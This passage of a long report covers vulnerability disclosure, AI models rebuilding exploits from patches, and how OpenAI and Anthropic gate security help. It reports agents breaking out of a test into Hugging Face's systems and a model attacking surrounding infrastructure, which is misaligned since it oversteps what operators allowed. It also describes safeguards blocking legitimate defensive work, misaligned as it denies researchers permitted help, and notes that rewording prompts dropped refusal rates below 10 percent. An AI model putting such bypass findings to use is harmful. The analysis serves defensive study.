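| 5 December, about 10:00 | 43 | First payload reaches VulnCheck's decoys |
| 5 December, 15:00 | 48 | CISA adds the flaw to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities |

The gap between the working exploit and the first known victims was therefore about nine hours. A skilled group could have built its own exploit on 3 December and used it quietly, and such an attack might not appear in any of these records.

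There is direct evidence that attackers copied public code. Attacks on Rapid7's honeypots used the same technique as the PoC of 4 December, with a different payload. Baines found that some probes contained the same arbitrary string of characters as a public exploit, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. This is better evidence than the correlations in the Kenna and Cyentia studies, because it links particular attacks to particular code. But that code was a reconstruction, so by withholding the original, the finder had delayed these attackers by only about a day.

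On the Japanese server, the first intruders installed software that mines cryptocurrency. Over the next two days others added several back doors, and the server logged suspicious requests from more than 100 addresses. Somebody then replaced the website with a notice in four languages urging the owner to install the patch. The owner learned of the attack only when a visitor reported the notice, more than 54 hours after the first break-in.

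### What withholding cost defenders

While the exploit was secret, website owners had no certain way to tell whether they were vulnerable. Good scanners could find unpatched servers, but some hosting companies had added protections that scanners couldn't detect, so a server that looked vulnerable might be safe. Davidson wrote on 4 December that the team could not share a conclusive test, and advised anyone in doubt to patch. Companies also received vulnerability reports based on scanner results, and many of these reports may have been false alarms.

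On 4 December, Rapid7's own scanner could report only that a server was potentially vulnerable. Working PoCs then appeared, which allowed the company to replace this on 5 December with a check that could confirm the vulnerability.

Fake PoCs caused the opposite error, because a site owner who tried one and saw it fail could conclude that the site was safe. Sylvie says that some scanning tools made this mistake and reported vulnerable sites as safe. Imperva's *Chain Reaction* (2025) adds that security teams had to sort through a large number of irrelevant attack attempts to find the real ones.

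Releasing the real exploit promptly would have given people something to check the fakes against. It wouldn't have prevented all the fakes, since a week later VulnCheck was still rejecting about as many exploits as it accepted. AWS also saw attackers wasting time on useless PoCs, so some of the confusion helped defenders for about a day.

Davidson and Sylvie had a financial interest in the delay, which Sylvie describes openly. As long as nobody else had the exploit, only they could demonstrate the flaw to companies that pay for such reports. They had spent the days before the disclosure listing suitable companies and checking which ran vulnerable software. A finder's judgment about how long to withhold an exploit may therefore not be entirely neutral. Their financial interest doesn't make the delay wrong, and publishing an exploit for such a severe flaw alongside the patch would have been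 hard to defend.

The advance work with firewall companies probably protected more websites than the secrecy did, though it did not replace patching. Sylvie got around one major firewall on the day of the disclosure and reported the method to its maker. Vercel then offered $50,000 for each new way past its own firewall and paid for 23.

Owners did have about 39 hours between the patch and the first known break-ins. It's unclear how many used that time to install it. The owner of the Japanese server didn't, and a scan reported a few days after the disclosure still found more than 77,000 vulnerable internet addresses.

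### How much information AI models need

People rebuilt the React2Shell exploit by combining a patch, an advisory and some firewall rules. Several studies have given AI models controlled amounts of similar material to see how much each part helps.

In an early study, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of tools, including a command line and web search, and asked it to exploit 15 known flaws in websites and other software. It exploited 13 of them (87 percent) when given the official CVE descriptions, but only one without them. GPT-4 had much more trouble finding flaws than exploiting ones that had been described to it.

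The 87 percent figure may overstate the model's ability to write exploits, because the flaws were already public and the model may have found exploit code online and adapted it. The drop to 7 percent without the CVE description matters more to a finder deciding what to publish, because every CVE record includes an ordinary description of this kind.

CyberGym, a 2025 benchmark, covers about 1,500 past flaws in open-source programs and divides the information into four levels.

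- At level 0, the model gets only the vulnerable program's source code.
- Level 1 adds a written description of the flaw.
- Level 2 adds a trace of what the program was doing when it crashed.
- Level 3 adds the patch and the repaired code.

*CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attempt counts as a success if the model's input crashes the old version of the software but not the patched one. In the original tests, GPT-4.1 succeeded on fewer than 4 percent of flaws when given only the code, and it did better with each further level of information. At level 1, which adds a description of the flaw, the best system in the first version of the study succeeded on about 12 percent. Less than a year later, in April 2026, Anthropic reported 83 percent for Claude Mythos Preview.

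Chen and colleagues asked 17 models to draft exploits for 68 known flaws, using six combinations of public documents about each flaw. The first contained only the CVE description, and the second added the CVE number. The next three added the entry from the US government's vulnerability database, a security advisory from GitHub, or both. The last also included related material from GitHub.

Scores rose substantially between the second and third combinations, when the models received the database entry, and then leveled off. If that pattern holds for real exploits, the routine public database entry gives a model most of the information it can use other than the patch, and a finder gains little by trimming the advisory once that entry is published.

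The evidence for this is weak, however, because nobody ran the exploits. Another model, GPT-5.2, compared each draft with a published exploit and gave it up to 26 points. Only five of those points were for targeting the right flaw in the right way, while others were for safe behavior and clear documentation. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on flaws that allow remote control, with 17 points, ahead of several much newer models. This suggests that the score measures more than the ability to attack.

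### From a patch to a crash in 12 minutes

The most direct test of reconstruction uses the Linux kernel, which runs on most servers and every Android phone. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 100 kernel flaws that researchers had already exploited in a Google contest. For each flaw, they gave an AI agent the patch and a virtual machine running the last kernel version before the patch. The agent could read the source code, write and run test programs, and inspect the results, but it had no internet access.

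With GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI coding model, the agent reproduced 56 of the 100 flaws on the first run. Successful reproductions took 12 minutes on average and at most 34. The run cost about $400 including failures, or roughly $7 per reproduced flaw. Repeated runs brought the total to 64, after which further runs added no more.

Each patch came with a message from the programmer who wrote it. Pu and colleagues sorted these messages by how much they disclosed and then repeated the test without them. The table combines the two sets of results.

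| What the message disclosed | Reproduced with the message | Reproduced without it |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of a flaw that anyone could trigger | 6 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| A flaw, but no steps to trigger it | 44 of 79 | 29 of 79 |
| Steps to trigger the flaw | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| All patches | 56 of 100 | 39 of 100 |

The code changes alone were enough for 39 flaws. Describing the flaw in general terms raised the success rate by 19 percentage points in the largest group. The groups with the most and the least informative messages are too small to say much about. Vague messages would therefore slow some attackers, but they would also make it harder for companies that maintain their own versions of Linux to see which changes are urgent.

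Memorization explains little of this, although many of the flaws had published exploits that the model could have seen in training. It reproduced 52 percent of the flaws patched after its training data ended (22 of 42) and 59 percent of the older ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Timing made a bigger difference. Some flaws appear only when two operations happen in the wrong order, and the agent reproduced 7 of 24 of these, compared with 49 of the 76 others. Pu and colleagues studied 13 flaws that the agent never reproduced and found that it had misunderstood the cause of eight. In one case, the patch and its message mentioned one object in memory but the damage happened to another, and the agent worked on the wrong one. The people who followed distractions in React's patch had made a similar mistake.

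Older automated methods were much slower. SyzDirect, a tool that predates language models and feeds the kernel semi-random inputs, reproduced 42 of 100 flaws in an earlier collection and took nearly 12 hours per success on average. Pu and colleagues could still set up 85 of those flaws, and their agent reproduced 57 of them in 17 minutes each.

Speed matters a lot for Linux because each distribution has to release its own update. Pu and colleagues note that copying a fix from the main public version often takes dozens of days and sometimes more than six months. During that time, even if the PoC is withheld, attackers can study the patch while many users have nothing to install.

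### From a crash to a working attack

In the kernel study, an attempt succeeded if it crashed the system. Pu and colleagues also built the kernel with a tool that detects memory errors as they happen. On an ordinary computer, the same errors might have no visible effect. An attacker who wants to control the system has to trigger the flaw reliably, get past the system's defenses and avoid causing a crash.

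Until early 2026, this last stage was much harder for models. Working with Mozilla, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 look for flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser, and the model found 22. Chen and colleagues note that when it then tried to write exploits, hundreds of attempts costing about $4,000 produced only two that worked.

This changed within months. When Anthropic repeated the Firefox experiment with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic also gave it a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws and asked it to choose the ones it might be able to exploit. It chose 40, and for more than half of them it wrote an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. Each example that Anthropic described in detail took less than a day.

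Withholding an exploit is supposed to make attackers write their own. For flaws of this kind, the strongest models can do that work in a day. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview for this reason, but the kernel study used a model that anyone could pay for, and other developers tend to match a leading model's abilities within months.

Turning a working exploit into an attack on a real target takes more work. The Firefox exploits ran against one component of the browser, without the sandbox that normally confines a malicious web page, so a real attacker would have needed at least one more flaw. In a laboratory, the target's exact version is also known, and the model can restart the machine after every mistake. An attacker on the internet may have to guess the version, get past a firewall and avoid detection.

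How much this matters depends on the flaw. React2Shell needed a single request and worked against websites in their default configuration, so attackers were reaching real victims about nine hours after the code became public. A flaw in a router with dozens of slightly different models might take weeks to exploit widely, even with a working exploit for one model.

Defenders can use the same models to write their own PoCs, so withholding one hinders defenders less as well as attackers. A security team that needs to test a patch could have a crash-only demonstration within minutes, though it might first have to get past a model's safety training. In early tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 refused more than 82 percent of requests for exploits and o3 about 40 percent. After small changes to the wording, the refusal rate was below 10 percent for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, so refusals are also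 unlikely to delay a determined attacker for long.

### What a delay buys

A simple calculation shows how reconstruction changes the value of withholding code. Suppose the number of unpatched computers halves every h days after the patch comes out, so the share still unpatched after t days is 2^(−t/h). If the finder withholds the exploit for d days and somebody else rebuilds and publishes it after r days, attackers have it after m days, where m is the smaller of d and r.

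Exposure here means the total time that unpatched computers spend at risk from a public exploit. If the exploit comes out with the patch, all of that time counts. If it comes out m days later, only the time after day m counts. From day m onward, the number of unpatched computers falls just as it did from day 0, except that it starts at 2^(−m/h) of its original level. The remaining exposure is therefore 2^(−m/h) of the total, and the share avoided is

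1 − 2^(−m/h).

The table applies this to code the finder withholds for 30 days. The two half-lives, 30 and 97 days, are close to the repair times the Cyentia Institute measured in its two studies.

| Time until someone else publishes an exploit | Exposure avoided if half patch in 30 days | Exposure avoided if half patch in 97 days |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 days | 50% | 19% |
| 14 days | 28% | 10% |
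| 7 days | 15% | 5% |
| 30 hours | 3% | 1% |

If someone rebuilds the exploit in 30 hours, it makes no difference whether the finder planned to withhold it for 30 days or 90. Project Zero's working assumption is that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as the patch is out. In that case, r is zero and withholding has no benefit. Project Zero gave this as one reason for abolishing soak time in November 2026, though it still withholds the details until its fixed deadline.

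These figures are illustrative and depend on strong assumptions, including that computers get patched at a steady rate. In practice, many programs update themselves within days, while some machines never receive the patch. If half of a program's users update within two days, even 30 hours of secrecy avoids 35 percent of the exposure. Short delays are therefore most useful for software that updates itself, such as browsers, and least useful for equipment that people must update by hand.

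The calculation also counts every day of exposure as equally dangerous. Attacks usually take time to build up, as they did with React2Shell, and the most attractive targets may patch first or be attacked first. The calculation leaves out attackers who knew about the flaw before the patch, and the disadvantage to defenders of not having the exploit.

Some exploits are also quicker to rebuild than others. Suppose half take 30 hours to rebuild and the other half take the full 30 days. With a half-life of 30 days, withholding avoids about 26 percent of the exposure on average, nearly all of it from the slower half. A finder who could tell the two kinds apart would withhold only the exploits that are hard to rebuild. The kernel study suggests some signs of difficulty, such as a dependence on precise timing or a patch that doesn't reveal the real damage.

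Finally, the formula assumes that all attackers get the exploit as soon as one person rebuilds it. That was roughly true of React2Shell, because maple3142 published the result. If the first people to succeed had kept it to themselves, most attackers would have had to wait or rebuild it themselves. Withholding has always relied on this restraint among researchers, but it gives less protection when each attacker can ask a model to rebuild the exploit privately for a few dollars or a few thousand.

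## How AI models describe a hazard without giving the steps

A researcher who withholds an exploit decides about a single flaw, but an AI developer must decide in advance how a model will answer millions of questions. OpenAI trains its models to leave the dangerous part out of an answer and write the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic also run separate programs, called classifiers, that can block an entire request or reply. Both companies relax these limits for security professionals whose identity they have checked.

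### From judging the request to judging the reply

OpenAI used to train the models in ChatGPT either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the person seemed to intend. This works badly when the intent is unclear. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) showed this with two requests for the same information, how to set off a pyrotechnic charge electrically from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise, including a list of parts, but refused the blunter one in a single sentence.

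The question could come from a fireworks technician or from someone building a bomb, and it is hard to tell which from the wording. Intent is also hard to judge in security questions. One of the paper's examples of a request with debatable intent is "exploit this buffer overflow", and the photo viewer's flaw is a buffer overflow.

OpenAI began to grade the model's reply instead of the user's request. Its policy on wrongdoing used to call for a refusal whenever a request looked too much like a request for instructions. Under the new test, "meaningful facilitation", a reply is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas for an attack can all count. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but no detailed instructions. Intent still matters when the user clearly states a wish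 to do harm, and the model should then refuse even if the information itself would be acceptable.

### How training produces a partial answer

In the first of two training stages, OpenAI adds the written safety policy for the topic to a prompt, tells a reasoning model to consult it, and records the model's reasoning and answer. Another model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the original prompt and the recorded response, without the policy text, so that it learns to reason about the policy even when the prompt doesn't include it.

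OpenAI had already used this procedure for o3, but then the model had only two options, to comply or refuse. Now it learns three kinds of reply:

- a full answer, if the request is harmless
- high-level guidance without operational steps, if the topic is restricted but not forbidden
- a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives, if the model can't safely answer any part of the request

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each reply gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation of the policy scores 0 for safety, and a borderline one scores somewhere in between. A reply can earn helpfulness directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and suggesting useful alternatives. The reward is the product of the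 two scores:

r = h × s.

Suppose someone pastes in the photo viewer's code and asks how to exploit the caption flaw. The scores below are invented.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working exploit | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| An explanation, a fix and most of a malicious picture | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| An explanation, a fix and advice on finding similar mistakes | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
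| A one-line refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The partial answer earns a higher reward than a one-line refusal. If OpenAI had rewarded only correct refusals, the one-line refusal would have scored just as well, and training would not have encouraged the model to explain anything.

Multiplying the scores discourages small violations but doesn't rule them out. If the graders gave the second reply 0.8 for safety instead of 0.6, its reward would be 0.64, and training would favor it over the safe one. In general, a reply with safety score s beats a fully safe reply of helpfulness h₀ whenever its helpfulness exceeds h₀/s. The safe reply is therefore easiest to beat when it is least helpful, which is often the case when the user wants exactly the steps it withholds. Rewarding indirect help raises the safe reply's score and makes it harder to beat.

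### What the training changed

Yuan and colleagues trained and compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in the safety method. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained with safe completions. The second comparison is more realistic but less controlled, since GPT-5 is a better model in other ways too.

The test set contained about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, two thirds of them about illegal activity. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use. Dual-use prompts seem legitimate but could serve a harmful purpose. Each model answered every prompt four times.

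On dual-use prompts, the safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe replies than the refusal-trained version, and its safe replies were slightly more helpful. GPT-5's safety rate on these prompts was 9 percentage points higher than o3's. This result is the most relevant to security questions because the improvement came on prompts where refusal training depended on guessing the user's intent.

The results for malicious prompts look better than they are. Helpfulness rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4, but a model could gain a point just by refusing more informatively, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a reply that offers only safety education scores 2. A model that tries to be useful will also sometimes say too much, and in the controlled comparison the new version was slightly less safe than the old one on malicious prompts about illegal activity.

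When the new models gave unsafe replies, those replies tended to be less harmful. A separate grader, which didn't have OpenAI's policy, rated the harm in each unsafe reply. On 620 prompts about biological risks, it found 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe replies moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5's. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, the new training made replies about half a point more helpful but no safer overall.

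Most of these grades came from AI models, and a model can learn to score well with a grader similar to the one used in training. Yuan and colleagues therefore also asked people to compare replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behavior. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without knowing which model wrote which reply or having OpenAI's policy to guide them.

| | Refusal training | Safe completions |
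|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The reviewers confirmed a large gain in helpfulness and a small one in safety. They rated a third fewer replies as clearly unsafe in the controlled pair, and half as many for GPT-5 as for o3, but they judged replies by general impression. None of these tests measured whether somebody could fill in the missing steps from another source, so they show that the model withholds more detail but not how much protection that gives.

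In the paper's showcase, GPT-5 declined to give figures for the pyrotechnic circuit, but it recommended the manufacturer's data sheet, which contains several of them, and offered a template of the circuit with the numbers left blank. This is a sensible reply to a technician, but it protects against anyone else only to the extent that the data sheet is hard to get.

### Partial answers in later models

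OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, still has a section on "safe completions." OpenAI tests the model on difficult conversations drawn from real use, chosen because earlier models handled them badly, and reports that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every category. The tests now also cover agents, where a harmful action counts against the model even if its final message is harmless.

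The card's main measure, the "safe completion rate", is the share of cases in which the model neither said nor did anything that OpenAI's policies forbid. A one-line refusal would count as safe, so a high rate isn't evidence that the model gives good partial answers. OpenAI tracks unnecessary refusals separately. It says Astra also improved on earlier models by that measure and added fewer judgmental caveats.

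Anthropic took a similar approach with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. According to Yuan and colleagues, its system card describes a preference for replies that comply with policy and are more helpful, though without a combined score like OpenAI's. Other researchers have tried to get the same effect without retraining the whole model. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's refusals toward explanations and safe alternatives without changing which requests it refuses.

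### Stopping the whole reply

A classifier is a separate model that reads a request, a reply or the main model's internal activity and estimates how likely the exchange is to be dangerous. If the estimate is too high, the system blocks the exchange. According to the security site AppSec Santa (2026), Anthropic added classifiers of this kind to Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and they scan each request before the model can respond.

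Suppose a programmer asks a model to explain the photo viewer's flaw, fix it, and then build a picture that takes over the unpatched version to prove that the fix matters. A model trained on safe completions can do the first two and decline the third. A classifier can only pass or block the whole request. If it blocks the request, the programmer gets neither the fix nor the exploit, and if it passes the request, it can't remove the exploit from the reply.

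A block can also affect later messages. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that when Claude's safeguards flag something earlier in a conversation, even a simple follow-up can fail, and researchers have to restart the session. One of them, Tim Becker, tried to resume several exploit development sessions and got the same error each time.

A defender can tell when an answer has been blocked. But if a model leaves something out without indicating it, the defender may mistake an incomplete test for a complete one, much as site owners did when a fake React2Shell exploit failed against their servers.

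The main weakness of a trained model is that people can write prompts, called jailbreaks, to get around its training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have an almost 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A classifier that stopped 90 percent of the successful attempts would cut that chance to about 8 percent.

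Real attempts aren't independent, and a prompt that gets past the model may get past the classifier too. The example still shows why developers want both. OpenAI also looks for misuse after the fact and can connect evidence from several conversations, which matters if someone splits a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions.

The layers also differ in how easily a developer can adjust them for one customer. OpenAI can switch off a classifier for an approved account, but the model still behaves as it was trained to. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* explains that OpenAI no longer screens requests from approved users of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refuses some of them, such as requests to attack a live system as a test. To change that, OpenAI trained a separate version of the model. It also trained Astra with an adjustable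 boundary, so the model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

### Where the developers draw the line

Both companies publish lists of security tasks and the access each requires. OpenAI set out three levels for GPT-5.5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page from October, lists what any user may do and what the company's classifiers may interrupt. The table applies both lists to the photo viewer and adds the matching grade of information from the disclosure scale.

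| Task | Grade of information | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the missing check | Root-cause explanation | All users | All users |
| Write the line that fixes it | Patch | All users | All users |
| Build a picture that crashes the viewer | Crash-only PoC | Trusted Access | Defense Access |
| Build a picture that takes over the viewer | Working exploit | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Red Team Access |
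| Build a reusable attack tool for testers | Packaged attack tool | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Red Team Access |

The main distinction is between explaining a flaw and demonstrating it. Neither company mentions explanations or crash tests by name, so the table relies on two assumptions. The first is that reviewing code includes explaining its flaws, since it is hard to do one without the other. The second is that a crash test counts as "vulnerability validation", which both companies reserve for verified users.

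The line is less clear in practice, because programmers who fix a bug often add a small test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one. For the photo viewer, that test would be a picture with an overlong caption, which is also a crash-only proof of concept. A request to "fix this and add a test" is therefore a request for both a fix and a proof of concept.

OpenAI's list isn't entirely consistent. OpenAI describes threat hunting, the search for intruders in one's own network, as defensive work, but assigns it to the most restricted model along with exploit development. It puts malware analysis at the middle level in one place and describes it as specialized, higher-risk work in another.

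Anthropic lets everyone look for flaws in "your own source code", but the model can't reliably identify whose code it is reading. Anyone can download an open-source program and present it as their own, so for such software the rule restricts honest users more than dishonest ones.

These defaults allow more disclosure than soak time does, because the model will explain the root cause to anyone who supplies the code. A finder observing soak time withholds the root cause as well as the exploit. The defaults are stricter than Rapid7's policy, under which full details normally follow the patch within a day.

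In July 2026, Anthropic divided what it blocks into two categories. Verified users can unlock high-risk dual use, such as exploiting vulnerabilities. Prohibited use, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, is off limits to almost everyone because it has little or no defensive purpose.

Developers have tightened their default safeguards as models have improved. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that ordinary users could use it to review code for security but not to create exploits. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reported that OpenAI tightened the safeguards again for GPT-6.2 in November and acknowledged that this might constrain some vulnerability research.

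### Access for verified defenders

Defenders need exploit code to test systems and write detection rules, so setting the same limit for everyone would hurt them. OpenAI began a program called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the program's principle that defenders should get advanced capabilities broadly, but that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". This resembles the linux-distros list, which also gives sensitive information early to people who can show they will use it for defense.

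Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the program expanded to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added a model that refused less and could analyze software without its source code. In August, OpenAI split the program into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes request screening. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to find unknown flaws and combine several exploits into one attack, according to The Hacker News (2026).

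Applicants have to explain who they are and what they plan to do, and OpenAI also considers how much they could contribute to wider security. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee access to the most permissive model. Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and can't pass their access on to customers. The Next Web adds that OpenAI monitors these accounts and has required a hardware security key for individual accounts since 1 September.

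Anthropic's program has three tiers, which Anthropic introduced in October.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it unlocks | Malware analysis, detection rules, incident response, confirming flaws | Exploit development, attack tools, authorized penetration tests | Tests of critical systems such as power grids; the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
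| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. A security firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recent credit for discovering a CVE-listed flaw, while a company's own testing team must document its security program and show that someone with authority approves each test. Anthropic decides on Specialized Access together with the US government.

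In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. It also generally requires users to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might repurpose the capabilities or pass them on.

The rule on individuals excludes some people who find serious flaws. An independent researcher can use Claude to confirm a vulnerability but can't get the tier for exploit development. Companies that pay for reports may want to see the full impact, and the finders of React2Shell prepared demonstrations for them with this in mind. To show that impact, the independent researcher would have to write the exploit by hand, join an organization or use another model.

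Verifying users doesn't remove every risk, because the model itself may overstep its limits. In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of exploit-writing skills broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In a similar test that OpenAI later built without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which introduced a new model for approved users in November, therefore emphasizes training the model to stay within the limits a researcher sets.

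### Defensive work that gets blocked

OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that their safeguards can block legitimate work. In July, OpenAI said the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and that this could create friction for harmless users. It gave them a button to retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model. This works for a simple question, but not for a problem that only the strongest model can solve. Anthropic warns that even approved users may find permitted work blocked.

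The public evidence is mostly anecdotal. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share their work. The tool refused, citing a usage policy violation. A writer at AppSec Santa got a similar message after asking it to analyze a worm that steals login details from Claude Code users.

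Flagging the question about git hooks looks like a false alarm, although attackers do hide malicious scripts in git hooks. Analyzing the worm was plainly defensive, but it is malware analysis, which Anthropic's classifiers may interrupt unless the user has verified access. The classifier may have worked as designed in that case. If so, the rule itself impedes defensive work, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't change that.

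OpenAI's best-known figure on these blocks comes from a test it wrote to measure how willing the model is to do advanced offensive work. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent of the test's sensitive requests, including some for exploit chains and ways around a login, as Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports. We can infer little from this result about how often an ordinary programmer gets blocked while fixing a bug.

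If attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier can block mostly legitimate requests. Suppose 50 of 10,000 security requests are malicious, and the classifier catches 90 percent of those but also blocks 2 percent of the legitimate ones. It would block 45 malicious requests and 199 legitimate ones, so about four in five blocks would be mistakes. The true rates could be quite different, and outsiders would need a random sample of blocked requests, reviewed by people who know security work, to work them out.

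Verification helps only those who apply in time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, but the first known React2Shell break-ins came about 39 hours after the disclosure. A team that applied only after the disclosure could still have been waiting for approval when the break-ins began.

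## Where the precedent holds for AI answers and where it fails

The case for partial AI answers rests on three premises, all familiar from software disclosure:

1. A description of a hazard helps people defend against it.
2. The operational steps mostly help attackers.
3. A writer can give the description without giving away the steps.

The conclusion is that an AI model should answer a question about a hazard by describing it and leaving out the steps.

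As with exploit code, the omitted part also has to stay out of attackers' reach long enough for defenders to use the time.

AI developers have borrowed from software security before. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because people could use it to mass-produce fake reviews and news. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how OpenAI's critics also argued from software, saying that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed one to study. Two master's students replicated GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. The paper warns that these arguments rely on facts about software that may not be true in other fields. It is about publishing research, but the same facts matter for AI answers.

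### Who uses the description and who uses the steps

A description helps defenders who didn't already know about the hazard and can do something about it. This is true of most software users, who have never heard of the flaw and can install the patch. But Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a warning is redundant when there is only one obvious way to misuse something. Explaining why a well-known poison is dangerous protects few people, because most already lock it away. Such answers are useful for other reasons, such as education, but that is a separate argument from the one about defense.

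The claim that operational steps mostly help attackers is doubtful for software. Security teams run exploits to test their systems, and the detection rules that Encore wrote depended on details that appear in exploits but rarely in official descriptions. An AI developer can reply that few people who ask a chatbot for an exploit are writing detection rules, and that those who are can apply for verified access. This is reasonable, though outsiders don't know what share of the requests comes from defenders.

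Detailed steps can favor attackers over defenders much more heavily outside software. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of uranium enrichment research, where the blueprint for a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. The premise that the steps mainly help attackers is therefore most convincing for hazards that least resemble software flaws.

### Where a description ends and the steps begin

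*WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer requests for information, includes a rule for drawing this line. An answer passes if a malicious reader would still have to supply all the key steps, and fails if it leaves the reader "measurably closer" to causing harm, even if it is incomplete. An answer can fail by naming a CVE or chemical precisely enough to narrow the reader's search substantially.

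Many security advisories would break a rule against giving attackers any meaningful help. An advisory has to name the program that users should update, which also shows attackers where to look. People who disclose vulnerabilities accept giving attackers some help in order to warn users, so the rule is stricter than the precedent.

Experts can agree on whether a request is benign or high-risk, at least in clear cases. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity experts reviewed 300 candidate requests and kept 150, divided equally into benign, ambiguous and high-risk. They kept a request only if all three agreed that it fit its category and was natural, self-contained and useful for the study. This selection probably removed some of the hardest cases, and a third of the requests they kept were deliberately ambiguous.

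Checking that an answer omits the steps is harder. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested whether AI models could do this for biology answers. Mahato made controlled changes to the answers, such as adding or deleting operational details, and asked models from three families to score the results on several criteria at once. The scores moved in the right direction only 36 to 59 percent of the time, below the 90 percent Mahato had required in advance. In a follow-up, asking about one criterion at a time raised accuracy by about 8 points, and replacing the continuous score with a few ordered grades raised it by about 11.

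The poor result is therefore partly due to how Mahato posed the question. It still matters because OpenAI's training for partial answers relies on AI graders to judge how much a reply gives away. OpenAI's graders probably do better than Mahato's, since they had a detailed policy to follow and human reviewers rated about 90 percent of the resulting replies safe.

Removing dangerous content also tends to remove harmless content. *RedacBench* (2026) tested how well eleven language models could delete sensitive information from texts. The most thorough model, GPT-5-mini, kept only 37.6 percent of the information that wasn't sensitive. A model that writes a partial answer from scratch has an easier task than one that edits someone else's text, because it can choose what to include.

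An AI developer doesn't need to separate useful information from dangerous detail perfectly. Limited disclosure has been useful even though some software flaws, such as a built-in password, can't be described in detail without enabling an attack. But if a finder reveals too much about a software flaw, the vendor can at least rush out a patch.

### Hazards without a fix

A disclosure delay is supposed to end once users have had time to install the fix. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, software is unusually well suited to such delays because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update automatically.

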